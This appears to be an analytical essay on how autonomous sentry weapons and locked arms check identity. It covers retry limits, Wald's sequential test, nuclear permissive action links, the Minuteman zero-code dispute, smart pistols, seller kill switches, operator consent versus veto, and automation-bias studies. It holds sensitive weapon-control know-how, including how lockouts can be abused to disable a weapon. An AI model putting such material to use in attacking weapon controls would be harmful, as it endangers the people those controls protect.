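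Testing for persistent failures takes a lot of people. According to Mansfield and Wayman's "Rule of 3", if a test of N independent trials produces no errors, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no more than about 3/N. To show that no more than one friend in 2,100 fails all three tries, an army would have to challenge roughly 6,300 different friends without any of them failing all three. Challenging 63 soldiers a hundred times each would be much easier, but Mansfield and Wayman warn that repeated samples from the same people don't give the same certainty. The 63 might not include anyone who is deaf, for example. Mansfield and Wayman also caution that a person's first attempt may fail more often than later ones, because he isn't yet used to the device.

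Failures cluster in certain people. A British identity-card trial in 2004 checked the faces of 2,000 people chosen to match the general population and of 750 disabled volunteers. Finextra's *ID card trial exposes biometric failings* reports that the face check worked for 69 per cent of the first group and 48 per cent of the second. Cameras have improved enormously since then, so these percentages are out of date. The trial's fingerprint scanner was also sometimes too small for people with large fingers, who presumably had the same trouble on every attempt.

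### A different question is worth more than a fourth

After three failures on the track, about 10 friends and 4.7 attackers remain. Asking for the password a fourth time gives each attacker another 2 per cent chance of passing and clears almost no friends. Suppose the robot instead uses a different check, such as lighting a sign that tells the man to stop and hold up his identity card to the camera. This check also lets through 2 per cent of attackers, and one in ten of the remaining friends fails it. About 1 friend and 4.6 attackers are then left, so the probability that someone who has failed both checks is hostile rises to 0.82. The new check may be much worse than the password for ordinary soldiers, since it fails 10 per cent of friends, but it is better here because most of those friends fail it for reasons that don't affect the password.

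Fingerprint searches give an idea of how different the second check needs to be from the first. In a 2003 NIST evaluation, the best system was right 98.6 per cent of the time with one finger, 99.6 per cent with two and 99.9 per cent with at least four, at a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. If two fingers failed independently, both would fail about 0.02 per cent of the time. The actual error with two fingers was 0.4 per cent, twenty times as much. This comparison is rough because the systems combined the fingers rather than trying each separately, but it suggests that whatever spoils one print, such as dry skin or a careless operator, often spoils the next.

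Later devices were also more accurate when they used more fingers. Biometric Update's *Contactless fingerprint biometrics accuracy improves with multiple fingers, NIST report shows* reports that contactless scanners that matched a single finger were only 60 to 70 per cent accurate. One device that used several fingers came within a fraction of a percentage point of the 99.5 per cent expected of ordinary contact scanners.

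A second identity check is of little use if it can fail for the same reason as the first. A deaf man who didn't answer one spoken question won't hear another. If a friendly aircraft's transponder has no power, an IFF challenge in another mode may also fail, but checking whether the aircraft is flying down its assigned corridor doesn't depend on the transponder. Designers should list the reasons friends fail the first check and choose the second accordingly.

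Some checks that seem strong also get weaker as the list of friends grows. If the robot compared a stranger's face with those of 500 soldiers, and each comparison had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, the stranger would have nearly a 5 per cent chance of matching somebody. This assumes that the comparisons are independent, as does *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* when it calculates how quickly an impostor will match one of many users.

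### Wald's test

With a fixed limit of three, the weapon questions someone who answers nonsense as many times as someone who is nearly right. During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald, working with the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, developed a better method for factory inspectors. They could examine items one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough to accept or reject the batch, instead of examining a fixed number from each batch.

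His sequential probability ratio test works by multiplying. After each answer, the tester divides the probability that an attacker would give it by the probability that a friend would, and multiplies the running total by the result. The total starts at 1. A failed challenge on the track has a ratio of 0.98 / 0.02, or 49, and a pass has a ratio of 1/49. Testing continues while the total stays between two bounds:

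- upper bound: (1 − β) / α
- lower bound: β / (1 − α)

Here α is the share of friends the test may wrongly classify as hostile, and β is the share of attackers it may wrongly classify as friends. If both are 1 per cent, the bounds are 99 and 1/99. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, provided the observations are independent and follow the assumed probabilities.

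Those bounds leave out how rare attackers are, which would be a serious omission for a gun. The odds that an arrival is hostile start at 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. A total of 99 raises them only to about 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33. The upper bound has to be 1,990 to meet the 0.91 threshold. A commander might set the lower bound at 0.04, which leaves one chance in 5,000 that the man is hostile. One correct password would then clear him, since 1/49 is about 0.02. Two independent failures would bring the total to 2,401, above the upper bound.

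But the ratio for each answer has to allow for the answers before it, and Wald's test will give wrong results if the designer multiplies by 49 every time. With half of the friends' failures persistent, a friend who has failed once has about an even chance of failing again, so the second failure multiplies the total by only 1.9. The third multiplies it by 0.99, which makes it very slight evidence that the target is a friend. The total stays at around 94, far below 1,990, however many times the robot asks. Failing the different check, which 98 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of the remaining friends do, multiplies the total by 9.8.

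It does allow the robot to use what the man actually said. Yesterday's password is a wrong answer, but friends may be much likelier to give it than attackers. If one friend in 200 gives it and only one attacker in 1,000 does, the ratio is 0.2, and the probability that he is hostile falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,000. A retry counter would have recorded a failure. (The army would need to revise these figures if the enemy had captured a patrol the day before.)

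Fingerprint tests also keep this kind of detail. NIST's *PFT III Datasets* averages the similarity scores from several fingers, so a near miss on one finger and a strong match on another can still identify someone. Turning each score into a pass or fail first would discard how close the near miss was and how strong the match was.

### How many questions fit

An inspector can keep testing light bulbs until he is satisfied. A weapon has only the time before the target arrives, and part of that must go on deciding and firing. If D is the distance to the defended point, v the closing speed, T the time needed to decide and fire, and q the time each question takes, the number of questions is:

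n = (D / v − T) / q, rounded down

Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ* says the colour camera on Samsung's SGR-A1 could detect movement up to 500 metres away. Other accounts give a much longer range, in miles. The speeds and delays in the next table are assumptions. Each spoken question and its answer take 10 seconds in total, and T is 10 seconds for a man and 15 seconds for an object in the air.

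| What approaches | Distance | Speed | Time to arrive | Spoken questions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man walking | 500 m | 1.4 m/s | 357 s | 34 |
| A man walking | 100 m | 1.4 m/s | 71 s | 6 |
| A man walking | 40 m | 1.4 m/s | 29 s | 1 |
| A man running | 40 m | 5 m/s | 8 s | 0 |
| A slower missile, or an aircraft | 15 km | 300 m/s | 50 s | 3 |
| A fast missile | 15 km | 900 m/s | 17 s | 0 |

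The 34 questions in the top row are mostly theoretical, because a man 500 metres away can't make himself heard. The robot detected the lost soldier at 40 metres, so it can ask him one question. A better sensor would help him more than a higher retry limit. So would replacing the first question with an order to stop, because if he stands still his closing speed is zero and the formula sets no limit on questions.

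IFF challenges take very little time. The fast missile leaves the crew less than two seconds, but at 250 challenges a second, a radio pointed at it could send about 400. An antenna that turns once every four seconds might not point at it at all in that time. The crew would also learn little more from 400 unanswered challenges than from the first ten, since neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder would reply. The missile's speed is much better evidence, because no airliner and hardly any friendly aircraft flies at 900 metres a second. The same speed that leaves so little time for challenges therefore rules out most innocent explanations. At 300 metres a second the crew has more time and needs it more, because the track could still be an aircraft with people aboard.

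### When time ends between the bounds

Wald's test has two possible results and assumes that the tester can continue until reaching one. A weapon often runs out of time first, so its designers have to add a third result, "undecided", and specify in advance what the weapon does in that case. If the software can record only "friend" or "hostile", it has to record every undecided case as one or the other. Recording these cases as hostile would lower the firing threshold without anyone having decided to lower it.

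Medical researchers have a similar problem when they check a drug trial several times before its planned end. Under a scheme that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, stopping early requires very strong evidence at the first check and less at later ones. These limits are set beforehand to keep the overall risk of a false positive at the level the researchers chose. If the results never cross the limit, the researchers can't claim that the drug works just because the trial is over. A robot's limits could also change with time if its designers set them beforehand to control the overall risk of shooting a friend. They would have to include in that risk the extra friends it might shoot at the last question, including those who fail every question.

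Using up the retries is not itself evidence of hostility, because the designer chose the limit before the person arrived. On the assumptions above, a man who has failed three times is an attacker with probability 0.32, whether the limit at his post is three or five. Similarly, he may run out of time because the robot detected him late, which can happen in fog.

What a person does while the robot is asking can be evidence, provided that he heard and understood the order to stop. If the robot can't tell whether he did, it shouldn't count each further step as a new refusal, because a deaf man walking home would then appear to refuse dozens of times in a minute.

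## Codes and lockouts on the weapon's own controls

A sentry gun also has to check the identity of anyone who gives it orders. It can refuse a wrong code whether a tired sergeant or a thief entered it, but it is harder to decide how many wrong codes it should allow before it locks.

Manufacturers of sentry guns publish almost nothing about how their weapons respond to a wrong code. The Super aEgis II turret, for example, needs an operator's password, but no known public source explains what it does after several wrong ones. Locks on nuclear weapons and handguns are better documented, and the designers of the two have chosen opposite defaults.

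### Always and never

American nuclear engineers follow what insiders call the "always/never rule". According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. The Department also requires that, until a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a nuclear detonation be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash.

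It gives no such figure for thieves or rogue officers, whose behaviour is much harder to put a probability on. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) states only that its measures "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

The requirements that a warhead always work when ordered and never detonate otherwise conflict. Electricity can reach its detonators only through two switches called stronglinks, each of which blocks the current until it receives its own signal. The physicist Sidney Drell, quoted in a history by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin on Columbia University's website, says tests suggest that a single stronglink fails to isolate the warhead in fewer than one accident in a thousand, so two independent ones meet the one-in-a-million requirement. But the weapon then works only if both switches close. If each had a one in a thousand chance of sticking when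 the President gave the order (an invented figure), about one weapon in 500 would fail. If the switches were instead side by side, so that either could pass the current, the weapon would almost always work, but the failure of either switch in an accident could set it off.

Stronglinks guard against lightning and stray current, not against people. A single wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe state, with no second try. Bellovin notes that some older designs could be reset for another attempt, and that these used a 47-bit signal instead of a 24-bit one. The extra length presumably made up for the extra tries.

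### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon until they enter a prescribed code. Its original purpose was to control American bombs on allied aircraft. Around 1960, an American inspection team in Europe found fully operational nuclear weapons loaded on German or Turkish aircraft, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if a pilot took off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

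Engineers built several categories of PAL. The table combines Bellovin's descriptions with the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), which lists no category E.

| Lock | Code | After wrong codes |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits, later four | No limit listed |
| Category A | Four digits | No limit listed |
| Category B | Four digits | Later versions allow a limited number of tries, then lock until reset |
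| Category C | Six digits, one code | Limited tries, then lockout |
| Category D | Six digits, several codes | Limited tries, then lockout |
| Category F | Twelve digits, several codes | Limited tries, then lockout |

Because the weapons use several codes, a commander can unlock a whole group with one transmission and leave the rest locked. Some codes are only for training, and others disarm or disable the weapon. Public sources don't give the number of wrong codes that triggers a lockout.

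They also disagree about how final the lockout is. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a lock that somebody can reset, at least in category B. Bellovin quotes a 1987 book by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, who wrote that too many false codes would leave a category D or F weapon inoperative until the weapons plant had reassembled it. Both could be right about different weapons. A country with thousands of warheads can do without one while the factory reassembles it, but a post with a single machine gun can't do without that gun.

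Troops about to lose a weapon to an enemy may want it disabled even if the enemy enters no wrong codes. Some weapons therefore have a command disablement system, which lets a person break essential components without an explosion. Others have an active protection system, which automatically damages or destroys critical parts if it detects tampering. The Department of Defense does not fit either system to every weapon. Automatic disablement works even after the guards are dead, but a false alarm would ruin a working weapon. Command disablement avoids that risk but requires someone to survive long enough to use it.

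### Resistance and the eight zeros

The American military resisted PALs for a long time because a lock could fail and stop a weapon from working when ordered, which threatens the "always" half of the rule. Bellovin writes that commanders accepted PALs because the locks let them spread weapons over many sites in a crisis without losing control over their use. An enemy would then find it harder to destroy all the weapons.

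Even so, installation was slow. In 1974, during fighting between two NATO members, probably Greece and Turkey, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons had no permissive action links (PALs), and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Bellovin dates full deployment to 1976, yet about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981. He presumably counts those locks as PALs. In a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer and nuclear scholar, blamed the same priorities for other dangers, writing that the perceived need for readily usable weapons overrode concern for their safety.

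The best-known story about these locks also comes from Blair, who claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Air Force had set the unlock code for Minuteman missiles to 00000000 because it worried more about delays to a launch than about an unauthorised one. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the Air Force denied this and told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

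Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The June 1973 edition instructed crews to keep the eight code wheels at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and its launch checklist had a step for turning the enabling switch but none for entering a code. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, then replaced the panels so that crews had to wait for a code in the launch order, and a manual from March 1978 included a step for entering it.

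The change came about because the command wanted fewer crews. That meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep, which broke the rule that two people must always watch each other. Blair quotes the command's official history for 1977, which describes removing the enabling code from the underground control centre to end the centre's "independent launch capability".

Blair has the better evidence. His claim that the wheels stayed at zero during a launch rests partly on his own memory and that of other crew members, but the missing checklist step supports it, and the Air Force's denial doesn't explain the 1977 change. The digits themselves matter less than where the code was kept. Until 1977 it was in the same room as the people it was supposed to restrain, so entering it didn't show that the President had given an order, whatever the digits were.

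### The lock on missile submarines

Missile submarines went without such a lock for much longer. Mel Lyman, a retired captain writing for the Naval Submarine League, explains that the Navy considered PALs redundant because so many people had to take part in a launch. The crew checked that a launch order had the right format and compared its authentication value with a sealed copy on board. The weapons crew could then comply only after hearing the captain announce the order over the loudspeakers and the executive officer repeat it by telephone. Bellovin adds that an enemy was unlikely to capture a submarine and that radio contact was unreliable. A lock that needed a code from shore might therefore have prevented an authorized launch in a war.

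War on the Rocks does describe PALs on submarine missile warheads, but only as protection during storage and transport. Technicians unlock them before fitting the warheads. On either account, the crew could launch at sea without unlocking a PAL.

A commission on nuclear safeguards that began work in 1992 recommended a different solution, which the Navy put into full use on 1 October 1997. The key that the captain needs to launch is now kept in a safe that the crew can't open without the launch message, which contains a value they use to work out the combination. A team on shore, split into two groups, sets the combination, and each group knows only half of it.

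The safe has two combination locks, and opening either one opens the door. If each lock jammed once in a thousand attempts for unrelated reasons, both would jam only once in a million. The spare lock helps meet the Navy's requirement that the new system neither delay a launch nor reduce the missiles' reliability. Lyman insists that the commission again rejected the idea of a rogue crew. It wanted the captain to be more confident that the order was genuine, since a working combination is a second proof that the message came from the right place.

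### Pistols that recognise their owner

A suspect may grab a police officer's pistol and fire it at the officer seconds later. A personalised gun fires only for authorised users, whom it recognises by a fingerprint, a face, a code or a radio ring.

In November 2016 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, published *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology*, which set out what police agencies would want from a pistol with this technology. The pistol must have a permanent lock that disables it except in authorised hands. If the lock malfunctions, the pistol must still be able to fire. Where radio interference could affect the lock, the pistol must also let the operator fire when it detects an attempt to block authorisation.

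The specification is therefore fail-deadly, the opposite of the rule for nuclear weapons. An officer draws his pistol because he thinks somebody is about to be killed, and he could die if a failed lock kept it from firing.

The requirement covers a lock that has broken, not one that is working but doesn't recognise the person holding the gun. If a sensor misreads an officer's muddy finger, the lock may register him as an unauthorised user and stay locked without detecting any malfunction. The specification tries to prevent this by requiring that the lock work in either hand, with or without gloves, and not slow the draw.

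With this default, a suspect who grabs a pistol with a broken lock can fire it. He could also fire an ordinary pistol, so the officer is worse off than with an ordinary pistol only if the officer has come to rely on the lock.

The Biofire Smart Gun, a current 9mm consumer pistol for home defence, is locked by default. It won't fire until it recognises an enrolled fingerprint or face, according to Gun Digest's *The Biofire Smart Gun*. If the owner drops it, it locks before it reaches the floor. This implies that it also stays locked if the sensors fail or the battery runs out, though Gun Digest reports that a charge lasts for months.

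When a gun's lock fails, it can be right for the gun to stay locked or to fire, depending on who is likely to be holding it. A police pistol is nearly always in its owner's holster, so it can make sense to let it fire. A gun kept on a bedside table may be picked up by a burglar or a small child. If the person holding it is an unauthorised user half the time, and a child shooting himself is at least as bad as an owner left defenceless, the gun should stay locked.

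### Little public testing

Biofire's lock has worked in demonstrations. WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition* describes one for the American broadcaster NPR, in which the founder, Kai Kloepfer, fired the gun and put it down, and it then did not fire for a reporter. AmmoLand's *Latest Smart Gun Fail Another Reason Why Gun Owners Don’t Trust Them* (2023), on a partisan gun site, quotes the Telegraph's account of another demonstration that year. The gun correctly did not fire for a stranger, but when Kloepfer took it back, it clicked twice without firing before it worked. He blamed a mechanical fault rather than the electronics.

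The police specification allows one malfunction in 2,000 rounds. If Kloepfer pulled the trigger ten times, a gun that just met that limit, and whose failures were unrelated, would misfire twice in about one of every 90,000 such demonstrations. A single fault probably caused both clicks, so the episode is evidence about the condition of that gun on that day but very little evidence about the design.

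There is hardly any better evidence on smart guns. The National Institute of Justice once ran a competition to test their reliability, but it chose no winners and dropped the later test stages, according to its page *Gun Safety Technology*. Maryland, which reviews the technology every year, asked Biofire for independent tests of its gun's reliability and resistance to hacking. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Twenty-Fourth Annual Report on the Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025) records that the company either couldn't provide them or wouldn't disclose them. The Board approved the gun for sale, but only as meeting the state's ordinary handgun rules.

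Board members also asked how police could test-fire a Biofire gun found at a crime scene. If the company could unlock it for them, the lock would have a bypass that someone else might find.

The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) counts three personalized handguns on sale, none proven to be broadly reliable. The Board knows of no public evaluation of the technology since 2013. One of the three, the Sentry, uses a radio ring to unlock. Its maker announced in April 2026 that a Texas sheriff's office was using it to transport prisoners. That seems a sensible place to start, because the person most likely to grab the gun is a prisoner sitting a few feet away without the ring.

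### How long to lock, and who unlocks

A lockout protects a code by limiting how many guesses a thief gets. The figures in the table hold if the army chose the code at random and each entry takes five seconds.

| Code length | Time to try every code if there is no limit | Chance of guessing it in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 14 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 digits | 58 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 digits | 158,000 years | 1 in 100 billion |

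If a four-digit lock allows unlimited guesses, a patient thief can open it in less than a day. Limiting the number of guesses makes even a short code useful, and the exact limit doesn't matter if the code is long.

The simplest lockout sets a fixed limit on failed code entries, such as five, after which the console accepts nothing until it is reset. It is easy to understand and test, but it locks out a sergeant who mistypes the code with cold hands just as it locks out a thief who is guessing.

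A growing delay is gentler than a permanent lockout. If the console waits one second after the first wrong code and doubles the wait each time, an operator who mistypes twice loses three seconds in total. Ten failures add up to about 17 minutes of waiting, and 20 add up to about 12 days. The delay never shuts the owner out permanently, which suits a weapon he may need at short notice.

A designer can also require a second person to reset the lock. This stops a thief from waiting out the lockout and one rogue operator from trying codes indefinitely. But the second person has to be reachable. If he is at headquarters and the radio is dead, the weapon stays locked.

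NIST combines these methods for ordinary computer accounts. The 2025 revision of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* limits an account to 100 consecutive failed attempts. The system may also impose waits that grow from 30 seconds up to an hour as the user nears that limit. Biometric checks allow five failures, or ten if the reader can detect fakes. After that, the system must either switch to another method or impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, up to a total of 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection.

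These limits are generous because NIST expects the owner of a locked account to have another way in, and the delay is rarely fatal. NIST also assumes a reasonably strong secret. Someone allowed a hundred guesses at a random four-digit code would have a 1% chance of finding it, which is far too high for a machine gun.

### Locking out the owner

Anyone who can cause failed attempts can use a lockout to stop the owner from firing the weapon, which is a form of denial-of-service attack. Suppose a gun's console uses a six-digit code and locks after five failures. An intruder has a 5 in a million chance of guessing the code and firing the gun, but can reliably disable it in less than half a minute by entering five wrong codes. Lowering the limit to three failures makes the code slightly harder to guess but the gun even easier to disable.

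How much this matters depends on who can reach the controls. An intruder at a keypad inside a guarded bunker has already got past the guards, and could probably cut a cable instead. A console that accepts commands over a network is much more exposed, because someone far away might lock it, perhaps along with every other gun on that network.

NIST says that lengthening the wait after each failed attempt, along with similar measures, can make it less likely that an attacker will lock out the real user. Weapon designers can use similar measures. A console could count failures separately for each terminal, so that wrong codes at one don't lock the others. It could also ignore any attempt made without a physical token, so that only someone who holds a token can use up the allowed attempts.

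A longer code is another remedy. Five tries at six digits and 500 tries at eight digits give a thief the same chance, so two more digits let the designer raise the limit a hundredfold and make accidental lockouts rare. The drawback is that people mistype long codes more often. If a frightened operator in gloves gets one digit in 20 wrong, he locks himself out after three tries about 2 per cent of the time with six digits and about 10 per cent with twelve, assuming his errors are unrelated. (Unique-signal engineers had the same trouble. Bellovin cites a study which found that asking people to type 24 bits was unreliable, and which suggested plugging in a key or scanning a bar code instead.)

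Designers also have to decide what a weapon does after a lockout. A gun that rejects new commands after five wrong codes could still finish a task that an authorised operator had already given it, or it could stop everything. If it stops, an intruder can disable it by entering five wrong codes. If it continues, an intruder can't redirect it, but an operator who has locked himself out may be unable to stop it. The safest arrangement is probably a cease-fire order that needs no code, since the worst an intruder can do with it is stop the gun from firing.

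### Weapons that the seller can switch off

In all these cases the weapon's owner also controls its codes. Some proposals would instead give the codes for an exported weapon to the country that sold it. In 2014, after Islamic State fighters captured American-made vehicles and weapons from the Iraqi army, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published in Scientific American, that heavy weapons should have a feature like the one that lets owners disable stolen phones. He cited PALs as a precedent.

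A seller could disable a captured weapon with a switch-off signal, or with an authorisation that expires unless the seller renews it. A captured missile launcher that never receives the signal, because it is in a cellar or the enemy is jamming the signal, can still fire. An authorisation expires even without contact. With renewals every 30 days, a launcher captured at a random moment would work for another 15 days on average. But if a loyal unit were cut off for a month, its launchers would also stop working, possibly during a siege. A shorter interval would disable captured launchers sooner, but also those of loyal units that lose contact.

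Machines with a data connection can be disabled remotely. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found that somebody had locked it remotely. Tractors are a fairly easy case because nobody dies if one stops in a field by mistake. An army that captures a tank also has more engineers, and more reason to get round the lock, than someone who steals a tractor.

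The strongest objection comes from buyers, who won't trust a weapon that somebody else can switch off. Their interests and the seller's may diverge in the war they bought it for. In March 2025, after Washington suspended military aid to Ukraine, people in several European countries asked whether the United States could disable the F-35 fighters their countries had bought. The Pentagon's F-35 office felt it had to reply that there was no kill switch, which suggests that it took the buyers' distrust seriously. But the aircraft still need American software updates and spare parts, and a seller who withholds those can gradually ground a fleet without a switch.

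American gun owners raise the same complaint about pistols. GunsAmerica's *As Obama Exits, DOJ Cements ‘Smart Gun’ Requirements*, a gun-trade blog post, warns that other people might remotely disable some smart guns regardless of the user's wishes, and that anyone can jam or imitate a radio system. It gives no example of this happening.

A disabling code also concentrates risk if every exported launcher accepts it. An enemy who stole the code could disable them all just before an attack, whereas five wrong entries at a console disable only one gun. Giving each weapon its own code would limit the damage, as would requiring both the buyer and the seller to consent. The consent requirement would also reassure the buyer, but it would be useless if the buyer's government had fallen or changed sides.

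PALs avoided most of this because the bombs on those German and Turkish aircraft remained American property, under American guard, and the allies had never expected to use them alone. Expiring codes might be similarly acceptable on shoulder-fired missiles given to an irregular force. Such a force has few other suppliers, and its missiles could later be used to shoot down an airliner. A government buying its main air defences can usually buy elsewhere, and it has good reason to refuse a battery that stops working if a foreign government changes its mind.

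## Asking a remote operator to confirm

A weapon that cannot confirm an identity can refer the case to an operator, who may be in a bunker behind the post or hundreds of kilometres away. About one in three people who fail three challenges on the track is an attacker. Asking a person seems sensible because that share is too low to justify automatic fire at the cautious threshold but still too high to ignore. How much a referral helps depends on what the operator can see, how long the operator has to decide, and what the weapon does if no answer comes.

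### From trigger to reply

No sentry gun manufacturer appears to have published how long a referral takes, so the times in this table are assumptions. They apply to the case of the lost soldier, whom the robot detected at 40 metres.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The man fails the challenge, or his probability of being hostile falls between the limits for holding and firing | 1 s |
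| Transmission | The robot sends video, sound, his distance and speed, and the answer he gave | 2 s |
| Alert | A tone sounds and the operator turns to the right screen | 5 s |
| Judgment | The operator watches, listens and chooses an answer | 15 s |
| Reply | The console adds proof of who sent the answer and transmits it | 2 s |
| Check | The robot confirms that the answer is genuine and still current | 1 s |

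The operator's reply takes 26 seconds in total, and a man walking 40 metres arrives in 29. If the robot spent ten seconds on the password before calling the operator, the reply would come seven seconds after the man arrived. It would be better for the robot to call the operator while challenging the man, and to tell him to stop.

Designers can use Chow's rule to decide when the weapon should ask the operator. Under this rule, the weapon refers a case when the expected harm from guessing is greater than the harm from asking. Designers can also require it to ask whenever it detects certain signs, such as raised hands.

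What the robot sends matters as much as how fast it sends it. A still picture uses little bandwidth but doesn't show a limp. If the robot reports only "password failed", the operator doesn't learn that this man gave yesterday's password, which is the most useful fact about him.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. "Confirm target?" invites the operator to say yes without looking, which he can't do if the question is "What do you see?" If he can choose only between "hostile" and "not hostile", he has to guess when he can't tell, and the robot will treat his guess as a judgment. A third button for "can't tell" avoids this, as long as the designers have decided what the robot does when he presses it.

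*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how people supervise drones, shows how short a handover can be. Participants watched ten 40-second flight videos. A sound warned them of a critical situation, the video ran for another ten seconds, and they then had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. The study examined how responsible people felt afterwards, so it doesn't establish that seven seconds is enough to decide well.

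The robot must also verify that the reply came from an authorised operator, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it concerns this man. An order to fire at the person in case 41 could kill an innocent person if the robot applied it to case 42. The reply should therefore carry the case number and an expiry time, which also protects against replay attacks.

### When no answer comes

A weapon that requires consent fires only if the operator approves, while one subject to veto fires unless the operator objects. These arrangements roughly match the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. They can give the same result when the operator is awake and quick, but if he says nothing, the weapon holds fire under consent and fires under veto.

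Suppose the operator has gone to fetch a colleague when the robot asks about the soldier, and the robot waits 20 seconds for a reply. When the time runs out, a robot that needs the operator's consent holds its fire, while one that fires unless the operator vetoes it shoots the soldier. If an attacker had been on the track instead, the consent rule would have let him keep walking and the veto rule would have stopped him.

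In every 1,000 arrivals, about 10 friends and 4.7 attackers fail all three challenges. If the operator misses one referral in five, he gives no answer for 2 of those friends and about 1 attacker. The weapon spares all three if it needs his consent to fire, but kills them if it fires unless he vetoes.

If the operator doesn't respond, a weapon that requires consent holds fire, while one that allows a veto fires. The lack of a response isn't evidence about whether the target is hostile, so in these cases the veto system does less expected harm only if the probability that the target is hostile is above the firing threshold. A veto is therefore a poor way to make up for weak evidence. Because the operator might miss the chance to use it, relying on a veto is justified only when the evidence would justify firing with no operator at all.

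A mistyped code also matters more under veto, where the robot fires unless the operator objects. An operator who mistypes the code while approving a shot can try again, but the robot may fire before he can correct a mistyped objection. An objection, like a cease-fire order, should therefore not require a code.

Operators may also find it too easy to do nothing under veto. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Letting a strike proceed by not vetoing it may well feel less like a decision to kill than pressing a button to authorise it.

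### What the operator knows that the robot doesn't

The operator can correct the robot only if he has information or skill that it lacks. He might know that a patrol reported a missing man at midnight. He might use the loudspeaker to ask the unidentified person which platoon he belongs to, or look through a second camera. If he sees only the same dark shape the robot detected, with the words "hostile, 0.95" beside it, he has little reason to disagree.

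In this example, which uses invented figures, two operators each review the same 10 friends and 4.7 attackers as before. The first has the patrol list and a working loudspeaker. He clears 8 of the friends and mistakenly clears 5 per cent of the attackers. He then approves shots at 2 friends and about 4.5 attackers, so 69 per cent of the people he approves shooting are hostile. The second has only the robot's picture and label, and clears 1 friend and 2 per cent of the attackers. He approves shots at 9 friends and 4.6 attackers, so his review raises the hostile share only from 32 to 34 per cent, while giving the impression that a person has checked.

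Even the better operator doesn't reach the cautious threshold of 0.91. A rule that lets the gun fire whenever a person approves relies on that person being right often enough, and somebody needs to test whether they are.

American rules may not require such a test for software that only advises. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence and recommend targets to commanders.

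### People who change their minds

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured it with a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked as containing enemies and four civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

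| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants' final answers were less accurate than chance because they followed a robot whose advice was random. They did so even though the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children and the robot had told them it could be wrong. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when it was a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent when it was a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box.

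The participants' deference to the robot can reasonably be defended. They never learned whether their answers were right, so they couldn't discover that it was guessing. In the laboratory, those who changed their first answers had rated their confidence in them at 49 per cent on average, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept theirs. It makes sense to defer to a partner you think is better at the task when you are unsure. Their mistake was to think the robot was better without evidence, and the online group rated it as more capable than themselves. The task also tested memory rather than the ability to recognise a soldier, and Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend it to model real military targeting.

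A much larger experiment found less deference. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then offered advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong. People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the trials with advice.

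Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more suggestible. The probability of switching answers after an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. These percentages measure how much the advice influenced people, but only indirectly how biased they were, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a correct one has used the machine well.

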